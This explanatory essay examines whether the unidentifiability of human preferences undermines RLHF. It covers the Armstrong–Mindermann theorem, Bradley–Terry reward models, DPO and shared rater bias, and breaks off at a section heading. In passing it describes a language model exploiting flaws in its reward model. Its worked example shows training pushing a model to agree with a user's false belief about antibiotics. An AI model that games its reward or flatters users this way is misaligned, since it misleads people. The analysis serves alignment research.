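# Does the unidentifiability of human preferences matter for training AI on human feedback?

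## What does the no-free-lunch result say about learning what people want?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover an agent's goals, usually a person's, from behaviour. For example, an engineer records how somebody drives, and an algorithm searches for goals that would explain the driving, so that a machine can pursue them on roads the driver never took. The method needs assumptions about how people turn goals into actions, because people forget things, misjudge odds and give in to habit, so their behaviour reflects their mistakes as well as their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the goals from the mistakes. They also argued that favouring simple explanations, the usual remedy when several theories fit the same data,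 does not help.

Computer scientists call this kind of result a no-free-lunch theorem, after older proofs that no search method beats any other across all possible problems. A method does better only if it relies on an assumption about the problem, and here that assumption has to be about human error. The same issue arises for language models because companies train them on people's judgements of their answers, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

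### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy, π, specifies what the person does in every situation, including situations that never come up. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour, with all the person's biases and errors. If a planner and a reward function together produce the observed policy, so that p(R) = π, the pair (p, R) is called a decomposition of that policy.

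A man who drinks four cups of coffee a day may like coffee and be acting sensibly on that preference. Or he may prefer to drink much less but be unable to wake up without it, in which case drinking four cups is a failing. These are two decompositions of the same policy, and a helpful assistant should serve him coffee under the first but help him cut down under the second. The example comes from a reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short blog post that restates the theorem. The same reader gives a more uncomfortable example. Someone who has never used heroin would, after trying it, behave much like a person who wants it, so an observer could conclude that people already want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it.

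Common sense rejects the heroin reading at once. The difficulty is to say what in the person's behaviour rules it out.

### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy perfectly, and so can already predict every action. They prove (Theorem 1) that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof is to let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. The theorem also says that if a planner can produce the policy at all, some reward function makes it do so. Behaviour therefore puts no restriction on the reward function and very little on the planner.

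The same point applies to probabilistic inference. To work out how strongly the behaviour supports a given reward function, a statistician has to add up the probability of that behaviour under every planner, weighting each planner by how plausible it was beforehand. The sum cannot be calculated without those weights. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise.

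Rival scientific theories can fit all the same data, usually without causing problems. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment can tell the two apart, so an engineer can use either. The choice of theory matters more for preferences, because someone may build a machine to act on them. Two accounts of the coffee drinker can agree about every cup he will ever drink and still lead the machine to do opposite things.

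The standard measure of the harm from a wrong guess about the reward function is regret, the gap between the value an agent achieves and the value it would have achieved had it known the true reward function. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already proved a bound on regret for a closely related problem, in which a machine sees a possibly falsified version of its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to learning human preferences. For any policy the machine follows, some reward function compatible with the evidence gives it at least half of the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

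The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the mirror image gives 1 minus the original reward at each step. Suppose the machine acts for ten steps. Under the original function, the best possible policy collects 9 points, the worst collects 1, and the machine's own policy collects 6, a regret of 3. Under the mirror image, the machine collects 4 and the best policy collects 9, a regret of 5. Whatever the machine does, the two regrets add up to 8, the difference between the best and worst scores, so one of them must be at least 4. If the evidence doesn't distinguish the two reward functions, the machine cannot guarantee a regret below 4.

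Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot whose sensor reports maximum reward whenever the robot stands in the shower. The shower may have short-circuited the sensor, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be the false one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a simpler case, a world with two states and two candidate reward functions, each rewarding a different state. No policy does better in the worst case than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value whichever candidate is true.

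Credit for the bound belongs mostly to the earlier work. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) told the authors that carrying the theorem over had taken little effort and urged them to emphasise their argument about simplicity. That was good advice, because the bound alone is easy to dismiss. It concerns the worst reward function on the list and attaches no probability to it. Anyone who considers some explanations of behaviour more likely than others can therefore discount the bound, and the obvious reason to consider them more likely is that they are simpler.

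### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible answer

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity does not rule out contrived decompositions, such as one whose planner ignores what the person wants. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They then give three decompositions that nobody would endorse but that are very short to describe.

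The indifferent planner returns the observed policy for every reward function, and it is paired with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and it is paired with a reward function that gives 1 for the action the person takes and 0 for any other. Reversing both parts of the greedy pair produces an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives -1 for the action the person takes and 0 for any other. All three pairs reproduce the policy exactly.

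The same reversal works on any decomposition, including the right one. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p would have done with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is the observed policy again, because the two minus signs cancel. In the case of the coffee drinker the candidates look like this:

| Decomposition | What it implies about the man | What a machine would do to maximise the reward |
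|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | He wants nothing and would act this way regardless | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever he does | He never makes a mistake | Keep him doing exactly what he does, slips included |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for whatever he does | Every act is the worst available to him | Prevent each of his acts |
| Sensible planner and reward, both reversed | He wants the opposite of what he really wants and pursues it backwards | Work against him |

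No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", recovers the policy from the pair. A program that computes the policy, in turn, needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, those lines are a loop that looks for the largest reward and a test of whether an action matches the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the lowest complexity any compatible pair can have, so the sensible pair can't be much simpler than they are. The reversed pair is about as complex as the sensible pair because a short program turns each into the other.

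What counts as "close" or "a few lines" depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single character "0" and the program for every other pair fills volumes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if the conversions between pairs never add more than c to the length of the shortest program. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum (Proposition 7) and the reversed pair is within c of the original (Proposition 8). They leave it to intuition which values of c are small enough to count as reasonable, and theorists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

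The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program, so a 20-bit gap makes the shorter explanation about a million times more probable. The NeurIPS referee raised a similar worry about the constant in an earlier draft and asked for an upper limit on it. For the reversed pair, the gap should be tiny in any ordinary programming language, since converting one into the other takes only two minus signs, but a prior could still slightly favor one of the two.

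Using another measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair stays near the minimum when the measure also counts computing time, and that the two greedy pairs do too if the planner can read the reward function's program. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures that combine them, using one in some situations and another in the rest.

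Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible decomposition is itself complex (Conjecture 9). They give three reasons. First, a decomposition has to quantify each bias exactly. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect looks stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, human judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians assess the same behaviour differently, and one person can change their mind during an experiment. Third, thinkers have looked for a simple rule that leads from behaviour to preferences for a very long time and have not found one. The referee at first called the underlying assumption strong and unjustified, then found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing and raised the score.

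If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior is misleading because it gives more weight to the degenerate pairs than to the sensible one. If the conjecture is false, the sensible pair is tied for simplest with its own reversal and the three degenerate pairs. In either case, a simplicity prior can favor the sensible pair only by whatever margin the constant allows. Most objections to the complexity argument come from people who doubt that a simplicity prior is the right one to use.

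The argument concerns only behaviour as seen from outside. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob while holding a strong hand. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want Bob, judge from his confident manner that he will win, and call to flatter him with a big pot. The two reward functions are exact opposites in that hand, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head, and tell what each part of it stood for, might see which reward function she was following. Otherwise, the observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want, or about what counts as a mistake, that observed behaviour cannot establish.

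### Ambiguities that do less damage

Researchers knew long before 2017 that behaviour underdetermines reward, and they have good answers to the older forms of the problem. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two of them. Representational unidentifiability arises because the same preferences can be expressed on different scales. An agent that values four outcomes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves in every environment just like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as a shopper makes the same choices whether prices are in dollars or cents. Experimental unidentifiability arises from observing behaviour in too few environments. A commuter who always walks past the bakery may like the bakery or may be taking the shortest route, and an observer can find out which by watching when another route is shorter.

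Amin and Singh proved that if an agent acts optimally, an experimenter who can design its environments freely needs only a small number of them to recover the reward function up to its units. That number grows with the logarithm of the size of the problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) similarly finds that two suitable environments are typically enough for agents that choose with a known kind of randomness. Both results assume that the planner is known. If the planner is also unknown, each new environment adds entries to the policy, but the indifferent and greedy pairs can be extended just as easily to cover them.

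Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. If the use is to find the best policy, ambiguity about the reward's units is harmless because changing the units doesn't change which policy is best. Ambiguity about its sign is harmful because reversing the sign makes the worst policy look best. Their analysis also covers data in which people compare two courses of action, the kind that developers of language models collect.

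### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is the standard account of the procedure for chatbots. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model trained to continue text from the internet, and taught it the form of a helpful reply by training it to imitate answers people had written. Learning from comparisons then took four steps.

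Ouyang and colleagues sampled between four and nine answers from the model for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a team of about 40 contractors ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. They then trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They adjusted it so that the difference between two answers' scores predicted the odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other, according to the Bradley–Terry model. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these differences, so the comparisons can't determine the zero point. This is a harmless example of representational unidentifiability, and they dealt with it by setting the average score of the human-written answers to 0.

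The last step optimises the language model itself. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Left alone, this process would find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, so the developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point. The penalty takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each answer the quantity to maximise is

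score − β × log (probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, used a β of 0.05 in most runs and 0.0325 with its larger reward models. At 0.05, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses about 0.12 points of reward. The KL penalty limits how far the model can chase a mistaken score. It contains no information about which scores are mistaken.

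The results were good enough to change the industry. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data agreed. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) now describes RLHF as one part of a longer process, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Lambert writes that RLHF is still the dominant method for the part that deals with human preferences.

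In the theorem's terms, the labeller is the observed agent, a prompt with two candidate answers is a situation, the labeller's choice is the action, and the reward function gives each answer a score. The planner is whatever turns the labeller's view of a good answer into the choice they record, including the effects of haste, fatigue and a weakness for confident prose. RLHF fixes the planner in advance rather than inferring it, by assuming that labellers choose the better answer more often than the worse one and that their mistakes are random. This rules out both the indifferent planner and the reversed reading, in which a labeller wants bad answers and chooses backwards.

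The theorem does not imply that RLHF must fail. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner needs some assumption about human error, and RLHF makes one. Papers still mention the two together. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) cites the theorem for the claim that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour alone, and a few sentences later presents RLHF as a way of giving a machine a partial encoding of human values. But RLHF starts from a strong assumption about the planner that the proof does not make, which leaves open whether the theorem still matters for RLHF.

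## How does a Bradley–Terry reward model decide what counts as a mistake?

RLHF's assumption about human error fits into a single formula. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points gives it a 95 per cent chance. Conversely, the difference in scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so if raters choose A three times as often as B, A's lead must be ln 3, or about 1.1 points.

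The statisticians Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952. Lambert explains that in the original version, each item has a positive strength, and its probability of beating another item is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as e^r gives the version above. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the model to train game-playing programs and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and trained a network to predict which clip the contractor would prefer. They compared the network's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

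### Fitting the scores

Developers often build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with one that returns a single number. At first these numbers mean nothing. For each recorded comparison the training loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as possible. A comparison costs 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

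Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 60 of them choose A. Raising A's lead in reward, r(A) − r(B), reduces the loss on those 60 comparisons and increases it on the other 40. The two effects balance when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, so A's lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that economists call this calculation a binary logit. They have long used it to estimate what people value from what they choose.

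### The planner inside the formula

The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random errors that grow rarer as the difference in value grows. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(k × reward), where k measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Most papers write this parameter as β, but k avoids confusion with the KL penalty. For a choice between two answers,

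P(A over B) = e^(k·r(A)) ÷ (e^(k·r(A)) + e^(k·r(B))) = σ(k × (r(A) − r(B))).

The second step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(k·r(A)). Setting k to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that when k is zero, the person chooses at random, and that as k grows without limit, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1.

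The assumption has theoretical support. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions a derivation in which finding the best option takes effort, so a person does not always find it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the same rule to many other kinds of human feedback, treating each as a choice from some set of options. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a second derivation, in which a rater perceives the value of each answer with a random error and picks whichever seems better. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the rater's choices obey the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. In this derivation, the errors on the two answers come from the same distribution, so they favour neither.

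In the theorem's terms, the formula is a planner, because it turns any reward function into a complete set of choice probabilities. Theorem 1 relied on being free to pick a different planner for each reward function, but RLHF uses this one for all of them. Fixing the planner also settles what counts as a mistake. When 60 raters choose A and 40 choose B, the fitted scores put A ahead, so the model classes the 40 votes for B as errors. If all 100 had chosen A, no finite lead would minimise the loss, and an error that every rater made would look like the strongest possible preference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticises a fixed k for treating every departure from the raters' true preferences as uniform random noise, with no place for systematic bias.

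Changing the assumed planner changes the fitted reward. Christiano and colleagues added a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one option is far better. The probability of choosing A then becomes 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05, and the same 60 votes out of 100 imply a lead of 0.452 instead of 0.405. The added mistakes are still random, so they cannot explain why raters would consistently choose the worse answer.

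### What unlimited comparisons determine

If the Bradley–Terry formula is true and developers can collect unlimited labels on every pair they care about, they can recover the difference between any two scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that comparisons identify only these differences, so they don't determine the zero point.

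The zero point can even differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal language model. Rawat gives a numerical example in which an operator can keep or replace an engine. One reward function assigns 1.0 to keeping it and −0.5 to replacing it at low mileage, and 0.2 and −0.5 at high mileage. A second predicts the same choices but assigns 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. Under both functions, the gap between keeping and replacing is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But the first function rates keeping a low-mileage engine above keeping a high-mileage one, and the second rates it slightly below. This ambiguity does no harm for a chatbot, because a chatbot chooses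 between answers to the prompt it has received, never between prompts.

Poor coverage is a more practical limit. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites a classical condition for recovering the scores of a fixed set of items, which is that a chain of wins must lead from any item to any other. If raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their choices can't show whether a certain poem is better than a certain program. In practice, nearly every answer in a preference dataset is unique, so developers rely on the network to estimate its score from those of similar answers.

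Even with perfect coverage, we cannot tell from comparisons how careful the raters are. If their carefulness, k, is unknown, a 60 per cent win rate determines only the product of k and the true difference in value. A careful rater with k = 4 and a value difference of about 0.1 prefers the better option as often as a careless rater with k = 0.1 and a difference of about 4. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, handle this by restricting each person's utilities to the range from 0 to 1 and using k to set the scale. Standard RLHF instead sets k to 1 and lets the size of the scores vary.

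This ambiguity is also mostly harmless. Doubling every score has the same effect on the final language model as halving the KL penalty, which developers have to tune anyway. The ambiguity matters more if raters take less care on some topics than on others. Raters who hurry through legal questions will produce smaller score differences there, as if they cared less about good legal answers. But as long as k is positive, the better answer still gets the higher score.

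### A bias that the raters share

The picture changes if something other than value sways the raters consistently. Let u(A) be how much a rater wants answer A, and let b(A) be the extra pull that A exerts for reasons the rater would not endorse, such as flattery or a confident tone. Write Δu for u(A) − u(B) and Δb for b(A) − b(B). If raters choose with probability

P(A over B) = σ(Δu + Δb),

then a reward model trained on their choices learns r = u + b, up to a constant. The fit is perfect. It would be equally perfect for any other pair of functions with the same sum, so one can pick any preference at all and find a bias that makes it consistent with the data.

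Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure flu. Answer A warmly agrees, while answer B bluntly explains that flu is caused by a virus and that antibiotics do not work on viruses. Raters choose A 60 per cent of the time, so the reward model learns to score A 0.405 higher than B. At least three explanations of the raters' choices fit this number.

| Account of the raters | Preference for A over B (Δu) | What turns it into choices | Fitted difference | Answer they want |
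|---|---|---|---|---|
| They like the agreeable answer better | 0.405 | Random error only | 0.405 | A, false |
| They want the truth, but agreement sways them | −1.0 | A bias of 1.405 towards A | 0.405 | B, true |
| They want the truth, but tend to pick what they like less | −0.405 | Backwards choice (k = −1) | 0.405 | B, true |

The third account is the reversed decomposition from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. It also fits the u + b formula, with a bias of 0.81 that cancels the preference and then pushes equally far the other way. Few people would take it seriously, and requiring k to be positive excludes it. The second account, by contrast, describes an ordinary human weakness. Without the bias, these raters would choose the false answer only 27 per cent of the time. Standard RLHF excludes this account too, by setting b to zero, and a developer who objects to that choice cannot use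 the comparisons as evidence against it.

Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the fitted difference more precise, but leaves the three accounts exactly as plausible relative to one another as they were at the start. With 100 independent judgements of this pair, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 0.8. With 10,000 it runs from 0.37 to 0.45, and with a million it extends less than 0.005 on either side of 0.405. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer, as some companies do, has the same limitation, because a rater swayed by agreement may sincerely report that the agreeable answer is much better.

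Some researchers estimate bias separately from value by making assumptions about how the bias is structured. *BA-DPO* (2026) builds on a model in which items belong to groups and each evaluator adds a personal bonus or penalty to one group. The bias cancels when both items come from the same group, so those comparisons reflect quality alone. Comparisons across groups can then show how evaluators' biases differ, because if one evaluator favours a group more than another does, their choices will diverge. But these comparisons can't show a bias that all evaluators share. If we add 1 point to the quality of every item in the favoured group and subtract 1 point from every evaluator's bias towards it, all predicted choices stay the same. To separate shared bias from quality, a modeller has to add a normative assumption, for example that the groups are equally good on average.

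Horter and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry formula but let k vary from one judgement to the next. A language model estimates how likely it is that each recorded choice reflects a cognitive bias, and choices that seem likely to be biased get a k close to zero. In their main tests, three out of four choices favoured the biased answer over the correct one. Lowering k equally for all judgements of such a pair would still leave the biased answer ahead. To reverse the result, judgements in favour of the correct answer need a k more than three times as large as judgements in favour of the biased one. The method can assign these different values because it assesses the answer the rater chose as well as the question. Horter and colleagues report that the resulting models favour unbiased answers more often. Their datasets contain questions such as probability puzzles, where researchers already know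 which answer is biased, so the method corrects the raters using a standard of correctness from outside their judgements.

### Which part of the assumption developers can test

Data can show that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, because the model requires the log-odds of different comparisons to add up. If raters prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time, the model predicts that they prefer A to C about 78 per cent of the time. If they prefer A to C only 55 per cent of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates. A single pair cannot test the model, since some difference in scores fits any rate between 0 and 1. Nine answers form 36 pairs but have only eight independent score differences, which leaves 28 rates to check.

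The clearest failure is a cycle, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences do show cycles, which arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. Raters might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. Lambert argues in the course notes *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that preferences in RLHF satisfy essentially none of the axioms that let economists represent preferences by a single utility function. These preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and mix many qualities into one judgement.

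Neither source reports how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits a typical preference dataset, and the way the data is collected can hide a poor fit. A labeller who ranks several answers from best to worst, as OpenAI's labellers did for InstructGPT, cannot record a cycle. If only one person judges each pair, developers have no win rates to compare and can check only how well the reward model predicts choices on average.

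Developers can also detect some biases by experiment. If raters favour whichever answer appears first, showing the same two answers in both orders will reveal the bias, and averaging the results will remove it. Horter and colleagues take this precaution with their language-model judge. Everyone agrees that position has nothing to do with quality, so its effect is clearly a mistake. A developer could likewise rewrite a blunt answer in a warmer tone and measure how many more votes it gets. But some users may want warmth, and the developer cannot tell from the experiment how much of the increase is preference and how much is bias.

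A test of fit cannot detect a bias that adds a fixed amount to an answer's score. Suppose every rater adds the same bonus, b, to the preference value, u, of any answer that agrees with the user. Each of these answers then has a fixed total, u + b, and the log-odds add up across comparisons just as they would if the total were pure preference. The bias produces no cycles or surprising choice rates. A developer who finds that the Bradley–Terry model fits well therefore knows that one score per answer explains the choices, but not what the score measures.

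### Disagreement between raters

A 60 per cent win rate can also arise without anyone making a mistake. Every rater may be torn and choose A six times out of ten, or 60 per cent of raters may firmly prefer A while 40 per cent firmly prefer B. If each person judges the pair once, both situations produce the same data, and the reward model learns the same score gap of 0.405. In the second situation, the formula treats a minority's settled preference as noise. Gölz and colleagues say that RLHF fits its scores to a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices at once.

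Optimising for this imaginary person can make real people worse off on average. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer A by 1 point, 30 per cent prefer B by 3 points, and each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Then A wins about 53 per cent of comparisons, and its learned reward is 0.10 higher than B's. Yet B is better for raters by an average of 0.2 points. The minority care three times as much, but a rater's influence is limited because they can choose B at most 100 per cent of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, then for every method that learns from such data, there is some population for which this loss is substantial. With utilities between 0 and 1 and k = 5, the best achievable average utility is, in the worst case, about 2.5 times what the method delivers.

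Developers can reduce this problem by recording who made each judgement and asking the same people about many pairs, which would show whether raters disagree with each other or are individually undecided. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers rather than comparisons of two. Identifying individual raters does not help with a bias they all share, because their choices look alike. Developers who treat disagreement and shared bias as the same problem may conclude that high agreement between raters makes a dataset trustworthy, even though raters who agree can still share a bias.

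### DPO makes the same assumption

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Its derivation still depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO worked at least as well as the older procedure and was much simpler to run.

The derivation starts from the language model that would maximise the reward minus the KL penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, this ideal model satisfies

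π(y given x) = π_start(y given x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x),

where π_start is the starting model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y given x) ÷ π_start(y given x)) + β × log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Rafailov and colleagues insert the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the language model until the formula predicts the raters' choices. An answer's score is now how much more probable it has become since the start of training. They describe the procedure as equivalent to fitting a Bradley–Terry model in another form. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO removes one source of error, because a separate reward model may score answers inaccurately when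 they are unlike those in its training data. But DPO still assumes that one score per answer explains the comparisons.

In the flu example, DPO therefore trains the model toward the same difference of 0.405. With β at 0.05, the value that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used in most runs, this difference multiplies the odds of the false answer by e^(0.405/0.05), or about 3,300. A model that started equally likely to give either answer would end up giving the false one 99.97 per cent of the time. Actual training only approximates this result, but a modest preference among raters can still become a near-certainty in the model. If the raters' true preference was −1.0, the same procedure without the bias would have made the true answer nearly certain.

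Several later methods replace the logistic formula. Identity preference optimisation uses a squared error, and for a 60 per cent win rate it aims for a difference of 0.2 instead of the logistic formula's 0.405. This limits how far the raters' lean towards one answer can push the model, but a false answer that wins most comparisons still comes out ahead. Lambert writes that in practice almost everyone reduces the data to a chosen and a rejected answer and trains with the Bradley–Terry loss.

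Rafailov and colleagues argue that a language model should know about a misconception that half of people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Training on preferences is meant to prevent this, and it does if raters reject the misconception. But if 60 per cent of raters share it and vote accordingly, DPO pushes the model to assert it nearly every time.

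## How far off is the learned reward when people do not choose as assumed?

Researchers can't easily check a learned reward function against what a real person wants, because nobody has an independent record of those wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people doesn't solve the problem, since their reports may also contain errors. They therefore simulated people and wrote the reward functions themselves, so they could measure how far each learned function was from the true one. Other researchers hire real people and tell them what to aim for, for example by stating the payoffs in dollars.

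Both designs can measure the harm caused by misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of human choice and how people choose. Most of these experiments predate 2025 and use very small worlds, such as grids of a few dozen squares and simple driving simulators.

### Short-sighted people in simulated worlds

The simulated people in Chan and colleagues' study plan with the Bellman equation, a standard formula for the value of a situation s:

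V(s) = the maximum over actions of the average of [reward + γ × V(next situation)].

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Each kind of irrationality changes one part of the formula. Short-sighted people use a low γ or look only a few steps ahead. Loss-averse people exaggerate penalties, and Boltzmann-rational people choose with random errors instead of always taking the maximum. Optimists inflate the probability of good outcomes. At one setting Chan and colleagues tested, an optimist treats a 50 per cent chance of winning 1 point rather than nothing as a 96 per cent chance.

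Chan and colleagues generated 20 random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions, and 64 possible reward functions. An algorithm observed up to 30 of a person's actions and updated the probability of each reward function by Bayes' rule. They scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward function. An algorithm that starts with equal probabilities and learns nothing has a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.2. A higher log loss means that the algorithm assigns the true reward function a lower probability after observing the person than it did before.

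Chan and colleagues compared reward inference that used the correct model of the person with reward inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model did much more damage than the person's irrationality. In some cases the algorithm would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its starting probabilities. The wrong model also made inference much worse in a driving simulator.

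In one of their examples, a walker crosses a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The walker plans at most four steps ahead, and only the bottom reward lies within that range, so the walker heads for it. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats the walker as having weighed both rewards, so it infers that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one, or more. In fact the top reward may be worth far more. If the walker takes the same route ten more times, the algorithm becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

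An algorithm that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, for example that the walker discounted later rewards steeply when the walker actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. But Chan and colleagues gave the algorithm a roughly correct description of the walker's irrationality, which the no-free-lunch theorem implies it could not have inferred from the walker's route alone.

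### Mistakes can reveal preferences

Chan and colleagues found that nearly every kind of irrationality, at some strength, made the reward function easier to infer than perfect rationality did, provided the algorithm had the correct model of how people choose. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. The researchers had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

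The driving simulator shows why. A driver has to merge near other cars, and the four possible reward functions differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in almost the same way under all four, so the algorithm learns almost nothing and still gives the true reward function a probability of about 25 per cent. A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if speed matters enough, and otherwise merges. Watching this driver raises the typical probability of the true reward function to about 50 per cent.

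Random errors can be informative in the same way. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals which one they prefer, but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational person might pick the better option 60 per cent of the time if the gap is small and 95 per cent of the time if it is large. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a perfectly rational person's choices do not help distinguish between the candidate reward functions, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choice rates identify the true one exactly. Bradley–Terry reward models depend on this effect because they estimate the size of a preference from how often raters go against it.

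They even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. But the benefit depends on a precise model of the irrationality, and their study offers no method for obtaining one.

### Overestimating how careful people are

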